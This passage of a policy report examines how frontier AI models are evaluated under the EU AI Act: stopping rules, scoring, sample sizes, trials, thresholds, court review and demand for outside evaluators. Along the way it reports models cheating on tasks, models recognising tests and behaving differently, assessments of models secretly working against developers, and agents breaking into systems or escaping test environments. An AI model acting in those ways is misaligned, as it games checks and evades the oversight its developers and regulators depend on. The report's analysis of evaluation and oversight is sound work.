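Under the proposal, evaluators stop after a light test, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, only if the model clearly fails it. If the result is unclear or worrying, or the model gets nearly every question right, they move on to realistic tasks with tools and longer running times. They keep testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. EU law's precautionary principle gives them a reason to continue when in doubt.

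This approach spares companies pointless expense, but it relies heavily on the light first test. The hypothetical developer's first hacking test made a dangerous model look harmless. The light test should therefore be easier than the real task, so that failing it is evidence that the model would fail the real task too, and the score that triggers the next test should be low.

What counts as "confident enough" will be a judgement until researchers agree on a measure of how informative a test is. The proposal grew out of AI Office workshops but is not official policy, so a developer could cite it to support its choice of tests but could not rely on it.

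### How scoring can change the result

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, where the model gets a task marked as solved without doing it as intended.

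The same choice could decide whether the hypothetical developer's model reaches its cyber limit. Suppose the model properly solves 120 of 1,000 hacking tasks and, in another 50, finds an answer file that someone left on the test server.

| How the developer counts the 50 tasks | Success rate | Upper end of the 95% interval | Limit of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 12.0% | about 14.0% | Below |
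| Leaves them out | 12.6% | about 14.7% | Below |
| As successes | 17.0% | about 19.3% | Exceeded |

How to score a cheated task depends on what the developer wants to know. In a test of whether a model can do a programmer's job, a cheated task is a failure, because the customer still doesn't have a working program. But a model that searches a server for something it was not supposed to find has done part of what a hacker does, so counting that as a failure in a test of cyber offence would hide the ability the test is meant to measure.

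Leaving out the tasks on which the model cheated is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, but it may have cheated because they were too hard.

The Code requires the developer to describe its scoring in the Model Report but does not prescribe how to score cheating. The developer can protect itself by choosing a rule before the test and also reporting the results under the other rules. If all the results fall on the same side of the 15% limit, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they do not, as in this example, the developer should not treat the model as safely below the limit.

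### What a large trial costs and leaves open

The most direct way to find out whether a model would help someone in a laboratory is to give people the model and see what they can do with it, because a score on written biology questions does not show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material.

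In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

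This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because participants were randomly assigned to groups and did real laboratory work. It suggests that the models available at the time did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

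The trial also took much longer than a typical safety test. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might make better use of a model's advice.

The AI Office could hardly require such a trial before every release. It would be better to run one occasionally and check whether cheaper tests predicted the result. Developers could rely on a written test between trials if its scores tracked how much models helped people in the laboratory. If high-scoring models repeatedly gave little help there, evaluators would know to give the score less weight.

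### What a test without failures proves

Safeguard tests often find no failures. If evaluators ask a chatbot 300 times how to produce a toxin and it refuses every time, they still can't conclude that it never answers.

If the chatbot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

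| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of attempts. If people made 100,000 such requests a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 1,000 harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the answers were mild insults, but even one correct answer might be too many if it gave instructions that could kill thousands of people.

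The trials are also rarely independent. Evaluators might write 30 different requests and reword each one ten times. If the chatbot nearly always treats all ten versions alike, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and a failure rate of almost 10% remains plausible.

Attackers choose their requests deliberately. A chatbot could refuse 999 out of 1,000 requests and still be easy to misuse if the wording that works is circulating online. Evaluators therefore need both large numbers of ordinary trials and expert attackers who search for weaknesses.

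### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same in the test as in use. The International AI Safety Report (2026), produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Suppose a model recognises 270 of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves in use, and 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. If the model recognises all 300, the evaluators learn only how it behaves when it detects a test.

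Evaluators can correct for a small number of trials by running more, but 30,000 tests that the model recognises are no better than 300, and evaluators don't usually know how many it recognised. A model may behave the same way even when it detects a test, so recognition alone does not prove that the result is wrong, but evaluators need some other reason to believe the result.

Evaluators can make tests harder for the model to recognise, for example by basing them on real conversations with personal details removed. They can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release.

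The AI Office is interested in the last method. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained to signatories in July 2026 how information about a model's use can complement pre-release tests. If the chatbot refused all 300 test requests but answered 2% of similar ones from real users, the developer would have to revise its assessment.

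Usage data arrive only after people could have misused the model. They also help little with a downloadable model, because the developer cannot see what it does on other people's computers. Most of the evidence for such a model has to come from tests before release, where it is most damaging if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Whether the result is good enough

Once a developer has a result it can trust, it needs to decide whether the risk is acceptable. There are several ways to set the limit.

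| Approach | Who sets the limit | Example for cyber offence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A regulator or standards body | No model may solve more than 10% of a common set of tasks | The same limit may be too strict for one model and too lenient for another |
| Provider's own criteria | The developer | The invented developer's limit of 15% | The developer may choose a convenient limit |
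| Safety case | Nobody in advance; the developer has to convince the regulator | An argument that filters, restricted access and protection against theft together keep the risk acceptable | Two cases are hard to compare, and a good writer can hide a weak point |

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) shows what fixed thresholds might look like. It grades AI systems from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, including safety and fairness. A system that acts unsafely in at least 20% of cases gets a 0 for safety, however well it does on other safety tests. A benchmark result does not count if there are signs that the model has already seen at least 40% of the benchmark.

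Such rules are easy to check and prevent a good average from hiding a serious failure. But the 20% threshold is arbitrary. An agent that acted unsafely 19% of the time would not receive the automatic 0, even if its job were to transfer money between bank accounts. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in practice, and they do not intend it to replace a legal conformity assessment. It also applies mainly to finished systems rather than to the models that Article 55 covers.

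The Code relies on the provider's own criteria, which are the risk tiers in the provider's Framework. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that this lets companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a common public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose.

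She somewhat overstates how little companies have to disclose, since signatories have to explain their tiers and test methods to the AI Office. But most of this never reaches the public, and two companies can describe the same choice so differently that even the Office has trouble comparing them. A taxonomy with an entry for how developers treat cheating, for instance, would make it easy to see that one developer counted cheated tasks as failures and another left them out.

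A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. The invented developer's case might make four claims: the filter stops nearly all attacks, only vetted companies can use the strongest cyber functions, thieves cannot get the parameters, and monitoring would reveal a new way around the filter. The developer would need evidence for each claim. Its test with the filter, in which experts solved 3% of the tasks, supports only the first claim.

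A safety case lets the regulator look for the weakest claim. If the developer had no good evidence about theft, the case would fail even though the 3% is far below the 15% limit. The Code already requires something similar, since a Model Report must justify the release. But a company writing a safety case wants to conclude that the release is justified, so someone with no interest in the release should try to refute the case. The argument also still needs limits, because otherwise "nearly all attacks" has no definite meaning.

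Companies may also argue that their model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. If a rival's model could solve 22% of the hacking tasks, a second model with the same ability might not help criminals much. At the July meeting, the AI Office told signatories they may use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The Office had not yet settled on a method for judging these claims.

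The restriction makes sense, because otherwise each company could cite the previous company's release to justify its own, and the accepted level of risk would rise without anyone deciding that it should. It is also one of the few public signs of what would not satisfy the Office. If a model exceeds its developer's own limit, a competitor's test results will not be enough to justify releasing it.

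### Standardised tests or expert judgement

If every developer ran the same hacking test with the same number of attempts, the AI Office could compare their models directly. A standard test would also give developers more legal certainty, since they would know before training a model how the Office would judge it.

One set of evaluations and documents that satisfied regulators in several countries could also save money. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that developers will adopt European methods worldwide if such a set is available. He points to AILuminate, a standardised benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 types of hazard, as a sign that this work is already under way. In October 2026, the G7 digital ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*,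 but they are still a long way from agreeing on a test.

The argument against a fixed test is that it becomes less informative as models improve and developers train for it. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed this, but a high score on those benchmarks then meant less. A developer could also train its chatbot to refuse the exact requests in a safety benchmark but still answer similar ones.

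When everyone uses the same test, they share its blind spots. In *Bench-2-CoP*, a single benchmark supplied over 96% of the questions on discriminatory bias. It covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, from a mainly Western point of view. A model could score very well on it and still treat people unfairly on grounds the benchmark's designers never considered.

Experts can respond to unexpected findings better than a fixed standard allows. A specialist who notices that a model is unusually good at writing convincing emails to bank staff can change the test that afternoon, while a standards committee might need years. But experts disagree, and the regulator often has to take their word for how thorough they were. A company could also choose the experts most likely to give a favourable assessment.

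Paskov and colleagues want standards that can change quickly, and propose that a group of independent researchers maintain them within the EU's existing advisory bodies. The Signatory Taskforce is not a substitute for this group because its members are the companies whose models the standards would cover.

Much of the conflict disappears if a standard fixes the method rather than the tasks. The standard could require ten attempts per task, realistic tools, a confidence interval and a stated rule for handling cheating, while an outside organisation kept the tasks secret and replaced them regularly. Experts would then search for dangers the standard test had missed. This would fit the wording of Article 55, which calls for standardised "protocols and tools" and does not mention a standard set of tasks. Secret tasks make it harder for a developer to prove that a bad result came from a faulty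 task, so the developer would need a way to have an independent expert check the tasks.

### How closely a court would check the Commission

A developer may believe its tests are sufficient when the Commission does not. If the Commission then restricts the model, the developer can go to the EU's Court of Justice, but the judges probably won't run the tests again.

Mougan and colleagues cite a line of rulings in which the Court left complex technical assessments largely to the responsible institution. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), it held that the Commission "must have a power of appraisal" in procedures involving such assessments. The Court took a similar approach to the European Central Bank's bond purchases in *Gauweiler* (2015) and *Weiss* (2018). If the AI Office gave sensible reasons for preferring a test with ten attempts to one with a single attempt, a court would probably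 accept its choice.

The Commission nevertheless lost the Munich case. The university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed a European manufacturer offered an equivalent instrument. The Court found that the Commission's experts lacked the necessary knowledge of the field, that the university had not had a proper chance to make its case, and that the Commission had not given adequate reasons. It declared the decision invalid without having to decide which microscope was better.

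A developer would therefore do better to challenge the Commission's procedure than its scientific judgement. The developer might show that the Office's hacking test contained a bug, that the evaluators had no experience in cybersecurity, or that the Office had ignored the developer's own results. The Office can guard against such challenges by recording why it chose a test, how it ran the test and how it answered the developer's objections.

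The same discretion would protect a lenient decision. If the Office accepted four days of testing as adequate, a court would be reluctant to call that a mistake. A member of the public who believed the model was dangerous might not even be able to bring the case, because EU law makes it hard for people to challenge a decision that does not affect them directly and individually.

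## Whether the Act increases demand for frontier safety evaluation

Whichever tests the AI Office accepts, the Act increases demand for frontier safety evaluation only if it leads to more testing than would have happened without it. It could do this in four ways:

- Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them.
- Providers of high-risk systems need test results and access from the developers whose models they use.
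- The AI Office buys evaluations and expertise.
- Other countries adopt similar rules.

Conformity assessment itself affects demand for frontier safety evaluation mainly through what providers of high-risk systems ask of model developers. It should lead to a lot of testing, but most of that testing will measure how accurate, fair and robust a system is in one particular use, and little of it will concern catastrophic misuse.

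### Duties on developers of the most capable models

Article 55 has the most direct effect on demand because it requires developers to evaluate their models. When Paskov and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024, the EU was the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models. Some developers already ran them voluntarily, so the requirement matters most for companies that had not started and for those that might cut their tests short when a competitor is about to release a better model.

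The Act's effect on demand for outside evaluators depends partly on how the Commission reads Article 55, which does not mention them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts to test them. If the Commission enforced that reading, Meta would need outside evaluators even though it has not signed the Code. However, her remark is not a formal interpretation, and a court would start from the text of Article 55.

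The Commission can also influence companies just by asking questions, because a company that has to describe its outside tests to a regulator has a reason to run substantive ones. The Commission's August requests covered the use of external experts, and Virkkunen said that the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

### An invented estimate of the demand for outside evaluators

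The yearly demand from the Code's requirement for outside evaluation is roughly:

models × share not exempt × 4 compulsory risks × weeks per evaluation × evaluators per team

The number of models developers notify each year is not public. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected "tens of models" to pass the compute threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data*, a second-hand report, put the total at more than 30 in May. It accumulated over several years and may include models that never reach the EU market. The illustration assumes 20 models a year.

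Each evaluation takes four weeks, based on the Code's figure of 20 business days. The team size of two and the 44-week working year are assumptions.

| Share not exempt | Evaluations a year | Person-weeks | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 640 | about 15 |
| 50% | 40 | 320 | about 7 |
| 25% | 20 | 160 | about 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 64 | about 1.5 |

The share matters a great deal, and it could easily be low. If a developer released one new flagship model and three smaller versions of it each year, it might treat the smaller versions as "similarly safe", which would reduce the share to 25%. If it also failed to find a qualified evaluator for one of the four risks, the share would fall below 20%.

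The estimate depends just as much on how long each evaluation takes. METR's study of AI development at Anthropic occupied four researchers for 11 weeks, which is a year's work for one person. If every evaluation took that much work, the estimate would rise to 80 full-time evaluators without exemptions and 20 at a share of 25%. If the AI Office accepted four-day evaluations, the time SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, three evaluators could do all the work even if no model were exempt.

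Eighty people would be few for the AI industry but a lot for a field with only a few dozen organisations. The estimate leaves out developers' own tests, which are probably a much larger source of demand, and monitoring after release. It also covers total demand rather than the increase caused by the Act. If developers would have commissioned half of these evaluations anyway, the Act would account for only half of the estimate.

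### What providers of high-risk systems ask of model developers

The recruitment firm cannot properly assess its CV-sorting tool without knowing something about the language model inside it, so Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the model's developer on information and access. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explicitly added AI models to the supplies this rule covers. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

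The firm might ask how well the model reads CVs in Polish, whether changing only the applicant's name changes its ranking, and how easily hidden text can manipulate it. These questions fit the risks that the Omnibus's recitals associate with high-risk systems, such as bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. The firm has no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because people don't buy CV tools for that purpose.

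Some tests are useful for both conformity assessment and frontier safety evaluation. For example, a developer might measure how easily hidden instructions can take control of its model. The result would help a recruitment firm that uses the model protect its rankings of applicants, and help evaluators judge whether criminals could hijack an AI agent that runs on the same model. Conformity assessment probably adds most to frontier safety evaluation through tests like these.

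Requests from customers may do more to standardise tests than to increase their number. If 500 firms built high-risk hiring tools on one model, its developer would probably run one set of tests and send every firm the same report rather than answer 500 different questionnaires. Each firm would still have to test its own tool, whose accuracy also depends on the firm's instructions to the model and on who applies.

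The original provider of an AI system must also cooperate with the new provider under Article 25(2) when another company makes the system high-risk, for example by selling a general chatbot as a tool for ranking applicants. Since the Omnibus, this cooperation expressly includes targeted technical access for testing and validation, where relevant. But the chatbot's developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk, which might take a single sentence in its terms of use. Article 25(4) contains no such exception for a developer that supplies a model for a high-risk tool.

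A small firm has little bargaining power over a large developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about its developer. The channel covers Articles 53 to 55 but not Article 25, so a firm whose supplier refused it access for testing might have to show that the supplier had also breached one of those three articles. The channel could be more useful for frontier safety, since a customer that suspects a developer of skipping its hacking tests can report a breach of Article 55.

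The Omnibus postponed Article 25, so it will not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Some firms may already be asking their suppliers for test results in preparation, but these requests are unlikely to explain much of any growth in frontier evaluation up to the end of 2026.

### Evaluations that the AI Office buys

The AI Office also adds to demand through its tender for technical assistance and its power to appoint experts. The immediate effect on the amount of testing is probably small, because good evaluators are scarce. A METR researcher who spends a month advising the Commission cannot spend that month testing a model for its developer. Public money increases the total amount of testing only if evaluation organisations use it to hire and train more people.

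Other governments were paying for frontier safety evaluation without the Act. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

The Office's purchases could have more influence on how evaluators test. A developer's test only has to work on its own models, but the Office needs one that it can run on models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and it can require this in a contract. It has a good opportunity to influence how AI agents are tested, because one part of the tender is devoted to them and the European Commission still describes its regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary".

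### Imitation abroad

Other countries have copied the Act's approach to high-risk systems more than its rules for general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It found that none of the other jurisdictions had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea came closest, with a capability criterion and a power to designate models.

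The survey's counts show how little of this activity requires a developer to test its model:

| Provisions on evaluation or verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| Mention self-assessment | 90 |
| Admit an independent third party | 30 |
| Are in binding law | 6 |
| Are in binding law and apply to the company that built the model | 2 |
| Mention tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do | 2 |

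The two binding duties on developers are Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law. The paper's abstract contradicts this count, stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding evaluation duties, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

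The survey also does not prove that the EU caused any of these rules. A country might regulate recruitment software because it already has laws against discrimination. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their framework partly on the AI Act, which made the EU likely to appear the most complete. The survey's largest gap for frontier evaluation is that it omits the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

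European rules could also spread without similar laws abroad if developers applied them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether developers would do so. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model worldwide while giving only European customers the full documentation, though he says frontier models may be an exception if their risks can be reduced only by changing the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that adapting it for each market would be too expensive.

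Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for testing, because a developer that has run a hacking test for the AI Office knows the result for every country where it sells that model. Christoph's argument still applies to the report, which the developer can send to the AI Office without showing anyone else.

### Looking for a change since August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The most useful evidence of their effect would be a count of the outside evaluations that developers disclosed in their system cards (the reports they publish with new models) before and after that date. Nobody appears to have published such a count, or similar figures over time for evaluators' staff and income.

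Much of the testing clearly predates the Act. Paskov and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already based their safety policies on evaluations. That spring, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, promised to consider the results of internal and external evaluations. A 2026 system card that describes outside tests is therefore weak evidence that the Act increased demand, since the same company might have published something similar two years earlier.

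The AI Office's technical talks with developers may well have changed some tests, but the European Commission has not published an example. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, more than a year after the duties began to apply, which is evidence against such an effect. This test shows that the Code's 20 days had not become universal, though it does not establish what most developers do.

Researchers could look for changes specific to the Code, such as public calls for evaluators that stay open for 20 business days, tests that last at least as long, and outside evaluations of all four compulsory risks. They could also compare Meta with the companies that signed the Safety and Security chapter. If the signatories' outside testing grew faster than Meta's after August 2025, the Code would be a plausible cause, although companies that already planned to test more may have been more willing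 to sign.

### Other reasons for developers to test more

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show how hard it is to separate the causes of demand for safety evaluation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will conduct two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

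OpenAI would probably have made at least some of these agreements without the AI Act. It connected them with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary US agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. It announced them after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and California had sued the company. However, OpenAI also needs outside evaluators in Europe because it signed the Code.

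The European Commission announced its workshop on embedded evaluations only after Anthropic had agreed to let Accenture's evaluators work inside the company. Here the companies' practice seems to have influenced the regulator at least as much as the reverse.

The effects of the summer 2026 incidents are especially difficult to separate from those of the Act. The incidents gave developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, and Borak notes that the Commission's first requests for information also came after them. The Act gave the Commission the power to require answers about general-purpose models, but the incidents may have affected when it asked and what it asked about.

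Laws in the United States also give developers reasons to test. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues say neither has a direct counterpart in the EU rules. Illinois's audit law and California's registry of auditors could increase demand for outside assessment. But if each jurisdiction defines the risks differently, developers may run more tests that are less standardised.

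Government purchasing can have a similar effect. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that US federal agencies buying large language models have had to ask suppliers for evaluation material since March 2026.

Voluntary arrangements can also weaken. Developers agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the US testing centre, but the Associated Press reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Article 55 would still apply if such arrangements ended, so the Act may do more to preserve frontier testing than to start it.

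### The case that the Act changes little

The exemptions could keep demand for outside tests low. At a share of 10%, the estimate above implies work for fewer than two people. But the exemption for similarly safe models should be hardest to use for a new flagship model with much stronger capabilities, which is also the model that most needs an outside test.

The Act may also miss some dangerous models before release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, so some specialists conclude that it does not apply. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. If the specialists are right, the Act creates less demand for tests of unreleased models,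 although signatories of the Code have agreed to run some tests during development.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who considers action against frontier developers politically fragile. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups did not take it for granted. Yet the Commission followed up its first requests that month by sending OpenAI and Anthropic further questions.

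Developers also object to the cost. Mills cites a survey for a trade association of app companies, which estimated that delayed AI launches cost European and British start-ups an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each per year. That figure has little bearing on frontier evaluation, because few start-ups train a model above the compute threshold. If each outside evaluation took a year of one person's work and cost €200,000 (an invented figure), testing 20 models for all four risks would cost the industry €16 million a year. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, a launch delay of several weeks could easily matter more than its share of that cost.

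The risk to trade secrets is a more serious drawback. Mills describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind and its partners encrypted the test questions and the model's parameters, so the evaluator never saw the parameters and the developer never saw the questions. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it is unclear whether the method would work for more complex models.

The delay of the high-risk rules strengthens the sceptic's case less than it might seem to. It postpones a great deal of testing for accuracy and bias, but the duties in Article 55 kept their original dates. The delay therefore affects frontier evaluation mainly through tests that serve both sets of rules, such as those for hidden instructions.

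### Paperwork in place of safety

A developer could meet every visible requirement and still do little to reduce the risk. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this "proxy compliance" and explain it with a mathematical model. An AI vendor chooses how much evidence to make available and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer can monitor the product, but monitoring is less worthwhile if switching to another vendor is expensive. The probability that usable evidence comes to light is:

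p = 1 − e^(−αt − βm)

Here t is how easy the vendor makes the product to audit, m is how closely the customer monitors it, and α and β measure how much each contributes. More openness makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor provides the minimum t that customers require and stops there. It then reduces the probability of harm by:

(λF/k) × (H + Δ)

λF is the scale of the penalty, and k reflects the cost of preventing harm. H is the pressure that comes from the vendor's own evidence and the customer's monitoring, while Δ is the pressure from independent audits. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm starts at 60% and λF/k equals 1.

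| Setting | H | Δ | Probability of harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 0.23 | 0 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.33 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit | 0.18 | 1 | 0% |

The independent audit accounts for most of the difference. Since Δ alone exceeds 0.6, the audit would remove all the harm in this example even if customers could not switch at all. But the values are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson have not measured how real vendors behave. The result also depends on an audit strong enough to create that much pressure.

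The minimum needed to show compliance with the AI Act might be a long Model Report and exactly 20 days of outside testing. A developer that previously gave evaluators two months could cut that to 20 days and call it good practice. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods is meant to prevent this, but the AI Office would have to notice the change and object.

Burnat and Davidson propose four remedies: independent audits, easier switching, incident reporting, and liability for harm whether or not an auditor finds evidence beforehand. The Act's rules for frontier models provide mainly for outside scrutiny and incident reports. The AI Office's power to test models can put pressure on developers before the Office uses it, if they expect the Office to use it and to test well.

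Incident reporting already has gaps. Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so the AI Office also needs to check how well developers monitor their models.
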